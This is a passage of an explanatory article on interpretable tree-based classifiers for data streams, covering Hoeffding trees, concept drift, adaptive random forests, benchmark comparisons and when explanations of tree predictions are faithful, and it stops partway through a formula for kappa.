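# Interpretable tree-based classifiers for data streams: what their explanations say and when they are faithful

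## Stream learning, decision trees and what a faithful explanation is

Stream classification is a branch of machine learning in which a program labels examples that arrive one at a time. An example might be a card payment or a set of sensor readings, and a label might be "fraud" or "normal". The program adjusts itself later, when the true label becomes known. The usual models are decision trees, which reach a label through a series of simple tests, and forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes trees that learn incrementally, and their derivatives, as the most commonly used methods in the field.

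A small decision tree that no longer changes is nearly self-explanatory, because anyone can follow the tests that led to a label. Whether a model explains itself becomes doubtful when a hundred trees vote, or when the model has kept learning since it made the prediction being explained. How much of an explanation correctly describes the computation behind a label, and for how long, depends on the stream, the model and the form of the explanation.

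### Data streams and their limits

Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define a data stream as a mode of access to data in which the learner receives example t at step t, with no advance indication of which example will be the last. A learner that predicts labels receives two streams. One contains the features of new examples, which need immediate predictions. The other contains features paired with true labels for training, and it runs at least one step behind because a label that has already arrived doesn't need to be predicted.

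The strict rules for this setting date from 2003, when Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten listed requirements for mining very large streams. Žliobaitė and Read (2023) reproduce them in *A Historical Context for Data Streams*. A system should spend a small, constant time on each record and use a fixed amount of main memory however many records it has seen. It should read each record at most once and have a usable model ready at any moment. Žliobaitė and Read point out that the single pass was at first only desirable and later became a rule. Many systems today can afford to keep some history, and doing so can help. Across 24 streams, Gower-Winter and Krempl found that ordinary trees rebuilt every 50 examples from the latest 500 ranked above all the incremental trees they tried.

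Explaining a past prediction requires the original example and the model as it was at the time, but a system that fully follows the 2003 list may have kept neither.

### Concept drift

The process that generates the data may also change. Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of the features X and the label Y, so that Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ₋₁(X, Y), where Pₜ is the distribution at time t. Since P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X), either factor can change, or both. If only P(X) changes, the learner receives unfamiliar examples but the old rule for labelling them still holds. This is called virtual drift. If P(Y | X) changes, the same features now require a different label, and the drift is real. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives an example of each: a weather model that starts to receive winter readings faces virtual drift, while a change in how likely an illness is,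 given the same symptoms, is real drift.

A change in the labelling rule and a change in the feature distribution call for different remedies. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares the two cases on artificial streams with a known change halfway through. When the labelling rule changed, a model left alone averaged 60.4% accuracy and a retrained one 86.2%. When only the feature distribution changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

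Researchers disagree about whether a predictable change counts as drift. Read and Žliobaitė define drift as unforeseeable, so they treat hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept itself. Gower-Winter and Krempl include cyclical patterns, such as weekday and weekend traffic, under "recurring drift". The wider definition suits trees better, because a tree without calendar features can't distinguish seasonal changes from unpredictable ones.

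### Test-then-train evaluation

With no fixed dataset there is no natural moment to set a test portion aside. Stream researchers therefore use every example twice: the model first predicts its label, the evaluator scores that prediction, and only then does the model learn from the example. This is test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation, an idea that Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trace to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1984. (*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) keeps the word "prequential" for versions that forget old results, but the two names are often interchangeable.)

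A plain average over the whole stream reacts slowly because old mistakes count as much as recent ones. To react faster, we can average only the last W results, using a sliding window, or use a fading factor α between 0 and 1, which gives the result from step k the weight (1 − α)αᵗ⁻ᵏ at time t. With α = 0.99, a result 100 steps old has about 37% of the weight of the newest one.

In its simple form, the scheme assumes that the true label arrives immediately. Prati and de Faria give the examples of card fraud, where a disputed payment may take weeks to confirm, and lending, where labels exist only for the applicants the lender accepted. When a label is late, the evaluator scores the prediction the model made when the example arrived. The model may have changed by the time the label arrives, and, as *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes, it might now predict differently for the same example.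 The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's rule. If faults become rarer, accuracy may rise or fall even if the tree recognises them as well as before.

### A decision tree and a forest

A hypothetical tree monitors an air compressor using examples that each hold three readings: oil temperature, air pressure and motor current. The tree tests the temperature first and, if the oil is hot, the pressure. A path is the series of tests that an example goes through from the top of the tree (the root) to an end point (a leaf), and this tree has three paths.

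| Path | Normal examples seen | Faulty examples seen | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil at 80 °C or below | 940 | 10 | normal |
| Oil above 80 °C, pressure at least 7 bar | 60 | 15 | normal |
| Oil above 80 °C, pressure below 7 bar | 5 | 45 | fault |

A compressor at 86 °C and 6.2 bar reaches the last leaf. Of the 50 earlier examples there, 45 were faulty, so the tree predicts a fault with a score of 0.9. The motor current doesn't affect the prediction because the tree never tests it.

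An algorithm builds such a tree from a stored dataset by finding the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, splitting the data there, and repeating the search within each part. A Hoeffding tree, the standard version for streams, keeps counts at its leaves and splits a leaf once a statistical bound suggests that the leaf has received enough examples to choose a split. Trees are clear but unstable. They tend to fit noise in the sample, and a somewhat different sample can yield a different tree.

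A random forest uses that instability to produce varied trees. Each tree learns from its own random resample of the data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest then combines the trees' predictions by voting or averaging. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases.

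Real trees do not err independently, because they learn from overlapping data. For averaged numerical outputs the effect has an exact form. If each of M trees has variance σ² (the amount by which its output would scatter across different training samples) and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

With ρ = 0.3 and 100 trees this comes to 0.307σ², which removes about two thirds of the variance. Independent trees would have reduced it to 0.01σ². Adding trees shrinks only the second term, which is why, as *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) explains, the designers of random forests worked to make the trees disagree. Averaging does not reduce bias, the error that the trees share on average. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) shows that a forest's bias equals that of any one of its trees. Forests therefore usually lower error,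 but not always, because where most trees are wrong about an example, the vote makes the mistake more certain. The adaptive random forest, a common choice for streams, applies the same idea to Hoeffding trees and replaces those whose errors signal drift.

Combining many trees can make a model more accurate but harder to read. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from survey answers with two models. The first was a single small tree that can be written out in full in four sentences, and it accounted for 28% of the variation in income on new data. The second used 500 boosted trees, each up to six tests deep and trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It accounted for 55% of the variation, but writing it out would take 32,000 sentences.

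### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, distinguish models that a person can understand directly, such as the compressor tree, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards, such as a ranking of features for a 100-tree forest. Researchers often use the number of splits or the depth of a tree to estimate how readable it is, because they lack a better measure. For streams, Haug and colleagues add that a person should also be able to understand the model's updates, for instance why it split a node at a particular moment.

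An explanation can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. In a single tree, the local explanation is one path through the full diagram, which is the global explanation. In a forest, even explaining one prediction involves a path from every tree. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that most explanation methods assume a model trained once on fixed data, and that their results can become outdated or misleading on a changing stream.

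Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prefers to avoid post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. This is a strong argument against offering a simple model as a replacement for a complicated one, but a weaker one against more modest statements. For example, "No tree in this forest tests the motor current" may be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the forest. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other.

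### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if its statements about how the model reached its output are true of that model. Jacovi and Goldberg, who work on natural language processing, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They doubt that any explanation method for models in their field will ever pass a strict yes-or-no test, and want faithfulness judged by degree instead. A language model's process is hidden, so researchers rely on indirect tests, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. In a tree, every test, threshold and count can be inspected, so a strict check is often possible, though it may take a lot of computation in a large forest.

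Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is different from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement.

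Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. If a broken sensor reports 95 °C on a healthy compressor and the pressure is a little low, the tree wrongly predicts a fault. Its path still correctly records how the tree reached that prediction, and it is useful because it leads the engineer to the sensor.

Agreement in predictions is easily mistaken for faithfulness. A common check trains a simpler model to imitate the original and measures its fidelity, the share of examples on which the two agree. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to the assumption that models that make the same predictions must also reach them in the same way. Rudin gives a counterexample. A model of reoffending may use only age and criminal history, but because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation that uses race can match its predictions closely. Anyone who read the imitation as an explanation would wrongly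 conclude that the original uses race.

Even a faithful explanation of a prediction may not identify the physical cause of a fault. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a maintenance engineer who confuses the two can lose a lot of money. Suppose the compressor tree predicts a fault and the path reads "oil above 80 °C, pressure below 7 bar". The path explains the prediction faithfully, but the physical cause may be a worn bearing that heats the oil, in which case a new cooler will not help. The explanation still gives the engineer the right place to start, because it lists the readings that triggered the alarm. An unfaithful explanation can send the engineer to a part that had nothing to do with the alarm, and the engineer could not detect the error from its wording.

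### Three questions to put to any explanation

An explanation may be about one tree, the forest's score or the forest's label. Suppose nine trees in ten vote "fault", giving a score of 0.9, and the forest raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.5. If the score would have been 0.6 with normal pressure, then low pressure raised the score by 0.3, but the forest would have raised the alarm anyway. An engineer who mistakes an explanation of the score for an explanation of the label will wrongly conclude that there would have been no alarm without the low pressure.

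A stream classifier keeps changing, so whether an explanation is faithful depends on which version of the model it is meant to explain. If a forest raises an alarm on Monday and an engineer opens the case on Thursday, the forest may have learned from thousands of further readings by then and may have replaced some of its trees. An explanation computed on Thursday can describe the current forest accurately and still be wrong about the one that raised the alarm.

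An explanation may list the tests on a path, assign each feature a number, name some feature values that guarantee the output, or present a second tree as a stand-in. Each kind needs its own standard of truth. For example, a compressor at 86 °C and 8 bar follows the path "oil above 80 °C, pressure at least 7 bar" to the label "normal". The path is correct as a record of the tests performed but misleading as a list of what the label depended on, because this tree predicts "normal" at 8 bar whatever the temperature.

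## Choosing a tree learner whose model stays readable

A path lists the tests that led to a label, but it doesn't show why the learning algorithm chose those tests or whether it would choose them again on current data. Some stream learners keep every split, while others replace whole branches or send one example down several branches at once. Their diagrams all look like ordinary decision trees, so a reader has to know which algorithm produced a tree to interpret it correctly.

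### How a Hoeffding tree grows

Domingos and Hulten published the Hoeffding tree in 2000, and most later stream trees modify it. The tree begins as a single leaf. When a labelled example arrives, the algorithm passes it down to a leaf, adds it to the counts there and discards it (Kourtellis, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016, *VHT*). The main counts, nᵢⱼₖ, are the numbers of examples at the leaf in which feature i had value j and the class was k. For numerical features such as temperature, the leaf stores a summary of the values instead.

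The algorithm can use these statistics to calculate how well each feature would separate the classes. A common measure is information gain, which is based on entropy. If a share pₖ of the examples belongs to class k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. With two classes, it is 0 when all examples share a class and 1 when both classes are equally common. The gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the groups it creates, weighted by group size.

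Suppose the compressor tree were still a single leaf holding all 1,075 examples from the earlier table, 70 of them faulty. Its entropy would be 0.3474. A split at 80 °C produces a cool group of 950 examples with 10 faults and a hot group of 125 examples with 60 faults. Their weighted average entropy is 0.1906, so the gain is 0.157.

That lead might vanish in the next thousand examples. The algorithm therefore compares the best feature with the runner-up, and splits the leaf only if their gains differ by more than the Hoeffding bound:

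ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the gain measure and δ is the error probability the user accepts. For information gain, R is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, so it is 1 for two classes. With δ = 10⁻⁷, ε is about 0.20 at n = 200 and 0.09 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,075, ε is 0.087, so the tree would split on temperature if no other feature had a gain above 0.070.

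One example hardly changes the counts, so the algorithm checks a leaf only periodically, for instance every 200 examples. It skips leaves that have received examples of only one class. It also includes "no split" among the candidates and does not split the leaf if that option ranks first.

The tree needs another rule for features that are almost equally good. Suppose pressure, at its best threshold, had a gain of 0.150, only 0.007 behind temperature. If the gap stayed the same, the leaf would need about 164,000 examples before ε fell below it. The user therefore sets a tie threshold, such as 0.05. Once ε falls below the tie threshold, which takes about 3,224 examples, the tree splits on whichever feature is ahead, however small its lead. With a check every 200 examples, the split happens at example 3,400.

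### What the chosen feature means

Köbschall, Hartung and Kramer (2024), in *Soft Hoeffding Tree*, state the usual guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, a split that passes the bound uses the feature the tree would have chosen after an infinite number of examples. The guarantee only compares single features at one leaf, on the examples that reach that leaf, and it assumes a stream without drift. It therefore doesn't establish that "temperature is the reason". Pressure might be nearly as informative, and if it carries much the same information as temperature, the tree may never test it further down.

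After a tie, even the narrow statement does not hold. The tree split on temperature because it was 0.007 ahead at example 3,400, and the same readings in another order could have put pressure at the root. The diagram doesn't show whether a split was a tie or a clear win. Kourtellis and colleagues therefore overstate the case for trees with near-ties when they write that a decision tree makes the importance of each attribute easy to understand. A developer can fix much of this by storing a few values with every split (n, ε, the two highest gains and the rule that applied), so that the explanation can show that pressure was a close second.

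The basic Hoeffding tree never revisits a split and can grow without limit on an endless stream, which Haug and colleagues count against its readability. Capping the tree's size may increase its loss only slightly. Köbschall and colleagues ran Hoeffding trees on 20 streams with and without a limit of 127 internal nodes. On forest cover data the average loss was 0.760 either way, and the largest increase on any stream was from 0.397 to 0.433. Some trees may never have reached the limit, though. A tree with 127 tests is also too large to take in at a glance, but a single path through it can still be short.

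### Does the bound justify a split?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Information gain is a nonlinear function of all the counts at a leaf, not an average of this kind. Köbschall and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, which they credit to Leszek Rutkowski and co-authors, but keep Hoeffding's bound as a heuristic. Rutkowski and co-authors instead proposed McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions of many independent inputs, provided that no single input can change the result much.

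*Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (Manapragada, Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes another mismatch. In the standard form of the inequality, a program would average the gain differences from successive checks, and n would be the number of checks. After 2,000 examples with a check every 200, n would be 10 and ε would be 0.90, so hardly any split could pass. Domingos and Hulten's own software and MOA, a Java toolkit for stream learning, instead use only the latest gain difference and set n to the number of examples, which lowers ε to 0.063. On 32 artificial streams, this shortcut lowered the Hoeffding tree's error on 19 and raised it on 10, too small a difference to show which version is more accurate.

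So 1 − δ is not the probability that a split is right. The record of the split is still accurate, because the algorithm did split the leaf when the gains differed by more than ε. But it doesn't give a reader statistical grounds to believe that the same feature would have the highest gain again.

### Thirteen unstated design decisions

The averaging shortcut is one of thirteen design decisions that Manapragada and colleagues found in the Hoeffding tree and the Hoeffding adaptive tree, a successor that replaces branches when their errors signal drift. The two algorithms' specifications leave these decisions open or contradict them. Manapragada and colleagues built stripped-down versions of both trees, then switched the decisions on, singly and in combination, and tested them on the same 32 streams. The table lists five that matter to a reader.

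| Decision | Tree | Streams with lower / higher error | Consequence for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a categorical feature again after the path has fixed its value | Hoeffding | 24 / 0 | Some tests on the path separate nothing |
| Include examples inherited from the parent in n | Hoeffding | 11 / 6 | ε shrinks faster than the leaf's own examples justify |
| Let an unfinished replacement branch vote | Adaptive | 26 / 6 | The displayed path may not determine the label |
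| Give examples random weights at the leaves | Adaptive | 23 / 9 | About a third of examples leave no trace in the counts |
| Replace a lower branch as soon as its alternative splits | Adaptive | 11 / 21 | The new branch may be no more accurate than the old one |

The tallies are less reliable than they look because many of the streams are near-duplicates. Four imitate a digital display and gave the same results as one another in nearly every test, and the same was true of four others built from waveforms.

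Repeated tests show how an implementation detail reaches the reader. Suppose one feature is the compressor's model, and a path already contains the test "model A". Every example at the leaf then has the value A, so testing the model again has a gain of zero. During drift, however, MOA's calculation can give the other features negative gains, and zero wins. The tree adds a second "model A" test with a single branch beneath it. This helps only because the new leaf starts with empty feature counts and so forgets the old concept. On one stream it cut the error from 18.8% to 0.7%. A reader can delete the second test without changing what the path means. (Repeated tests on a numerical reading are another matter, since "above 80 °C" followed by "above 95 °C" narrows the range.)

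The tree can get this benefit without a longer path. When Manapragada and colleagues cleared the leaf's counts directly, without adding the empty test, error fell on 23 streams and rose on one.

Every new leaf starts with empty feature counts, because the tree hasn't kept the examples needed to fill them. To measure the effect, Manapragada and colleagues built a tree that stored every example and gave each new leaf its full history. After an abrupt change at example 150,000, that tree recovered far more slowly than the one whose new leaves started with empty feature counts. A new leaf does inherit a share of its parent's class counts, so if it shows "45 faulty out of 50", some of those 50 examples may have arrived before the leaf existed.

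### Trees that replace their own branches

The Hoeffding adaptive tree has a change detector at each node. When a detector signals a change, the tree starts growing an alternative branch from new examples and switches to it once it makes fewer errors than the old one. A person can in principle follow this, because the current path is an ordinary decision-tree path and a log can record the alarm, the two error rates and the date of the switch.

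In practice, whether an explanation is faithful depends on the software. If alternative branches vote, the label combines the displayed branch with another that is still under construction, so an explanation that shows only the displayed branch is incomplete. If the program replaces a branch as soon as the alternative splits, it is false to say that the tree switched because the new branch was more accurate. Such implementation choices also arise outside MOA. Before testing the adaptive tree in another toolkit, scikit-multiflow, Haug and colleagues had to turn off random sampling at the leaves.

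The Extremely Fast Decision Tree, which Manapragada, Webb and Salehi introduced in 2018, splits early and revises its splits later. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) give its rules in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*. The tree compares the best feature with no split, instead of with the second-best feature. In the compressor example, temperature's gain of 0.157 would exceed ε after about 330 examples, even though pressure's gain is only 0.007 lower. The Hoeffding tree would have waited until the tie rule applied at 3,224 examples. The earlier split is evidence that splitting on temperature is better than not splitting, but not that temperature is better than pressure.

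Because it splits early, the tree also keeps counts at internal nodes and rechecks their splits, by default every 2,000 examples. If another feature now beats the current one by more than ε, a new split replaces the whole branch. Any test can therefore change, and a change near the root can remove all the paths below it. Any single version is as readable as a Hoeffding tree of the same size, but its explanations need a date because the tree may change later. Near-ties can take a long time to resolve here too. If pressure turned out to be the better feature by 0.007, the tree would again need about 164,000 examples to replace the split.

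### The Dynamic Model Tree

Haug and colleagues designed the Dynamic Model Tree so that a person could understand every update. Each node, internal or leaf, contains a small logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The regressions at internal nodes keep learning after the node splits. The tree uses the regressions' loss instead of entropy. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log P(label | features), which is low when the regressions gave high probabilities to the labels that occurred.

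If L(S) is the loss of the regression at node S, and J runs over the leaves below an internal node I, three gains govern all changes to the tree's structure:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Split leaf S into C and D | L(S) − L(C) − L(D) |
| Replace the branch below I with a new split into C and D | Σ L(J) − L(C) − L(D) |
| Turn I back into a leaf | Σ L(J) − L(I) |

These rules give the tree two properties. "Consistency with parent splits" means that a split never increases the tree's estimated loss. "Model minimality" means that if a subtree has the same loss as the full tree, the algorithm keeps the version with fewer parameters. The algorithm removes branches that no longer reduce the loss, so the tree adapts to drift without a separate detector.

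Noise alone would often produce a small positive gain, so Haug and colleagues add a threshold based on the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises a model for each parameter. If every regression has k parameters, a leaf splits only when the gain is at least k − ln η, where η is a tolerance chosen by the user. For the compressor's three readings and a constant, k is 4, and with η = 10⁻⁷ the threshold is about 20.1. At that gain, the two new regressions together make the observed labels over 500 million times as probable as the old one did.

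This answers "why did the tree split here?" better than entropy can. Hot and cool compressors needed different rules, and the gain estimates how much using separate rules reduces the loss. It is only an estimate because training regressions for every possible split would take too much computation, so the tree approximates each candidate's loss from one small adjustment of the current weights. The tree also stores only a limited number of candidates, by default three times the number of features, so it can't guarantee that no better split existed. With a threshold, it also keeps some branches whose removal would bring only a slight gain, which weakens the minimality property.

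Haug and colleagues also treat a large change in the gains as a sign that the labelling rule has changed. This assumes that the regressions fit well. Early in a stream, when the first regression is still adjusting from its random starting weights, the gains could change just as much without drift.

The drawback of this design is that its leaves are harder to read. Each path ends in a weighted sum of all the features, so the motor current can affect the label even though no test uses it. But one regression can express a sloping boundary ("the hotter the oil, the more pressure it needs") that an ordinary tree has to approximate with many tests, and in Haug and colleagues' benchmark the Dynamic Model Tree needed fewer splits on average than any of the Hoeffding trees. It suits readers who are comfortable with weights, but a small Hoeffding tree with majority-class leaves is easier to follow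 for someone who wants only a short list of conditions.

### Soft Hoeffding trees

Köbschall and colleagues wanted a tree that developers could train together with a neural network, which requires an output that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Their soft Hoeffding tree gives up the single path to achieve this. At each internal node, the share of an example that goes left is

P(left) = α · S(w · x) + (1 − α) · 1[xₐ < θ].

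The last factor is an ordinary test that equals 1 if feature a is below the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. S(w · x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a weighted sum of all the features. The user sets α. At α = 0 each example follows one path, as in a Hoeffding tree, and at α = 1 the readable tests do not affect the route.

The tree predicts by adding up the outputs of all the leaves that the example reaches, each multiplied by the share of the example that arrives there. Köbschall and colleagues used α = 0.3 when they compared their tree's transparency with that of a fully soft one, so the readable test controlled 70% of the routing at each node. After seven tests, the share that reaches the leaf at the end of the readable path could be as low as 0.7⁷, or about 8%. The path would then record the tests correctly but explain the prediction poorly. A faithful explanation has to list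 every leaf that contributes substantially, along with its share.

The transparency measure in the same comparison doesn't capture this. It counts the important features at a node. A feature in the weighted sum counts if α times its share of the sum is at least 1/p, where p is the number of features, and the readable test adds one if 1 − α is at least 1/p. The compressor has three features, so with α = 0.3 nothing in the weighted sum can reach one third, and the count is always one, even if the sum diverts 30% of the example at every node. The measure also doesn't include the number of leaves involved. Köbschall and colleagues call transparency hard to quantify and name a user study as a next step.

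The experimental set-up for soft Hoeffding trees would complicate explanations further. A normalising layer rescales the readings before they reach the tree, so the thresholds are no longer in degrees or bar. Each prediction also comes from whichever tree in a pool has the lowest estimated loss, so an explanation must identify that tree. Soft Hoeffding trees estimated class probabilities better than Hoeffding trees on 12 of 20 streams. Fully soft trees beat them on 19 of the 20. That is a modest gain for giving up a single decision path, so soft Hoeffding trees make sense mainly where the tree has to be part of a neural network.

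### Tree learners from 2026

The Local Adaptive Streaming Tree, an earlier design by Assis and colleagues, splits a leaf when a change detector there signals a change in the error rate or the mix of classes, and it accepts any feature with a gain above zero. This causes problems in an ensemble, where the trees all start with nearly the same outputs, their detectors respond at nearly the same moments, and random sampling can decide when they split. The group's new Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees therefore combine the detector's signals with periodic checks, which use the Hoeffding tree's rule in one version and the Extremely Fast Decision Tree's in the other.

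A split in such a tree may have passed the bound, come from the tie rule or followed an alarm, and the log should record which. An alarm shows when something changed at that leaf, but it gives little reason to trust the choice of feature, because the chosen feature doesn't have to beat its rivals by any margin.

Assis and colleagues report tree size, as the mean number of nodes per tree, along with memory use and processing time for ensembles of 100 trees. The adaptive splits produce larger trees, which they regard as useful because larger trees differ more from one another. The version of the Hoeffding-based tree that monitors the mix of classes had a better F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) than the Hoeffding tree in 75% of their comparisons on real data. The gains were concentrated on data with many classes. However, larger trees are harder to read, and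 on two-class problems like the compressor's they brought little gain in accuracy.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's time neutralising tree learns from stored examples rather than in a single pass, and in their tests they rebuilt it from scratch every 50 examples. At each node under construction, the algorithm compares the best split on a feature with the best split on arrival time. If time has the higher gain by more than a set margin, old and new examples in that region probably have conflicting labels. The algorithm then divides the node's examples into periods and uses the latest as its reference. It keeps an older period only if a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than another, finds no significant difference between that period's labels and the latest ones. It ignores the other periods when building that part of the tree, but can use their examples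 again if an old concept returns.

The finished tree contains no tests on time and doesn't change between rebuilds, so a developer who saves each version can reproduce any past prediction exactly. This is hard to do with a tree that changes after every example. The diagram doesn't show which periods were kept at each node. The explanation should include them, because one branch may be based on a year of readings and its neighbour on a week. The diagram also doesn't show that leaves with mixed classes contain a logistic regression, which means the path doesn't always determine the label. With more than two classes, the filter can mistake different periods for similar ones, because the U test ranks labels by their code numbers. For example, a period split evenly between classes 1 and 3 can pass as similar to one made up entirely of class 2.

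Constant rebuilding also makes the tree's history hard to explain, because two successive versions may have no splits in common. An ordinary tree rebuilt on the same schedule has the same problem, but its explanation doesn't have to cover filtered periods, and it is only slightly less accurate. Gower-Winter and Krempl ranked the methods over 24 streams by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance. When trained on the latest 500 examples, the time neutralising tree had a mean rank of 4.8 and the ordinary tree 5.2. The ranking does not take tree size into account, although removing contradictory examples before a split could plausibly make the trees smaller.

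## Deciding whether a forest is worth its loss of readability

A single Hoeffding tree may already be too large to take in at a glance, and a forest contains many of them. Assis and colleagues measured adaptive random forests of 100 Hoeffding trees and found an average of 684 nodes per tree, or about 68,000 per forest. A user who chooses a forest gives up a readable model in the hope of making fewer errors. The reduction in errors depends on the stream, the leaf classifiers and the scoring method, so a published benchmark is only a rough guide.

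### How an adaptive random forest works

In *Adaptive random forests for evolving data stream classification* (2017), Gomes, Bifet and colleagues built their algorithm from Hoeffding trees with naive Bayes leaves, which estimate the probability of each class by treating the features as independent within a class. When a labelled example arrives, the program scores each tree's prediction, updates that tree's accuracy and then trains the tree on the example.

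An ordinary random forest draws a separate resample of the stored data for each tree. A stream learner has no stored data, so for each tree and each example it draws a random whole number k from a Poisson distribution, and the tree learns from the example as if it had arrived k times. With a mean of 1, which imitates ordinary resampling, a tree skips 37% of the examples, uses 37% once and repeats the other 26%. Gomes and colleagues use a mean of 6, so a tree skips about one example in 400 and counts a typical one six times. A leaf that shows "45 faulty out of 50" may therefore rest on only eight or nine different examples. The copies also count towards n in the Hoeffding bound, so the bound shrinks faster than the evidence justifies.

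Each new leaf receives a random subset of the features and can split only on those. With M features, the subset contains √M + 1 of them, rounded to a whole number. For 54 features that is 8, so the feature a leaf splits on may be the best of those 8 but not of all 54. The compressor has only three readings, so every subset would contain all of them and the trees would differ only through resampling. The algorithm also checks leaves for possible splits every 50 examples and never prunes. The resulting trees are deep and differ from one another, which helps the vote but makes each tree harder to read.

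Two change detectors monitor each tree's errors. When the more sensitive one gives a warning, the program starts a background tree that learns from the stream but doesn't vote. If the stricter detector later signals drift, the background tree replaces the old one. A forest of 100 trees may hold up to 200 at a time.

Each tree's vote is weighted by its accuracy since the tree was last reset. Suppose three trees have accuracies of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. If the first predicts a fault and the others predict "normal", the forest predicts a fault, by 0.95 to 0.90. An explanation that only counts trees would wrongly give the forest's prediction as "normal".

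Gomes and colleagues switched parts of the algorithm off to see what each contributed. The table gives average accuracy for forests of 100 trees.

| Version | 10 artificial streams | 5 real streams |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 83.72% | 88.13% |
| Equal votes | 83.67% | 88.11% |
| No background trees | 83.78% | 88.23% |
| No drift detection, equal votes | 75.87% | 86.52% |

The first three versions did not differ significantly. Equal votes would make a forest easier to explain with almost no loss of accuracy, and removing background trees would leave less history to log. Replacing outdated trees does help, but the gain was much smaller on the real streams than on the artificial ones, nearly all of which had drift built in.

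### The 2022 benchmark

Haug and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct comparison of accuracy and tree size. They tested their Dynamic Model Tree, which has a small regression at each node, against several Hoeffding trees on 13 data sets.

| Model | Mean F1 | Mean splits | Mean parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 17.7 | 290 |
| Hoeffding tree, naive Bayes leaves | 0.77 | 678.8 | 14,731 |
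| Adaptive random forest, three trees | 0.76 | – | – |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 0.73 | 27.0 | 55 |
| Hoeffding tree, majority-class leaves | 0.70 | 188.5 | 378 |

A readable tree scored higher than the forest, but the forest had only three trees, where Gomes and colleagues used 100, and its trees had majority-class leaves. Compared with the like-for-like single tree in the last row, the three trees raised the mean F1 from 0.70 to 0.76. Haug and colleagues did not test for significance. They point out that reshuffling a stream to obtain repeated measurements creates artificial drift.

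The Dynamic Model Tree's lead over the forest also depends heavily on one artificial stream, Hyperplane, where the tree scored 0.84 and the forest 0.64. In Hyperplane, a sloping boundary in 50 dimensions separates the classes, which suits the tree's regressions. Without that stream, the two averages would be about equal.

The split counts need even more care. Haug and colleagues count one split for every test in the tree. If the leaves contain classifiers, they add one split per leaf for two-class problems and one per class per leaf for the rest. On the SEA stream, which has two classes, the tree with majority-class leaves averaged 588.4 splits. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so adding 589.4 leaves gives 1,177.8, which is exactly the count for the tree with naive Bayes leaves. The same arithmetic works on the other streams, so the mean counts of 188.5 for majority-class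 leaves and 678.8 for naive Bayes leaves describe the same diagrams. The naive Bayes leaves raised F1 by 0.07 without changing any tests, by changing how each leaf's label is computed, which the diagram doesn't show.

Under the same rule, some of the Dynamic Model Trees had almost no tests. The tree for the Poker-Hand data had 9.0 splits throughout, and the data have nine classes, so it consisted of one regression and no tests. On the two streams of insect sensor readings, the trees averaged less than one test. Such a model is small, but its reader has to interpret weights instead of following a path. If we count parameters instead of splits, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree is the smallest model in the table.

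### How repeated labels inflate accuracy

Consecutive examples in a stream often share a label. A compressor that is faulty at one reading is usually still faulty at the next, so a rule that ignores the sensors and repeats the last label can score very well.

Suppose the 70 faulty readings among the compressor's 1,075 came in five unbroken episodes. A classifier that repeats the last label would be wrong on the first reading of each episode and the first reading after it, making 10 errors for an accuracy of 99.1%. The compressor tree makes 30 errors on the same readings, for an accuracy of 97.2%, and always predicting "normal" makes 70, for an accuracy of 93.5%.

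These two simple rules are the standard baselines. To compare a model that has accuracy p with a baseline that has accuracy p₀, evaluators calculate

κ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

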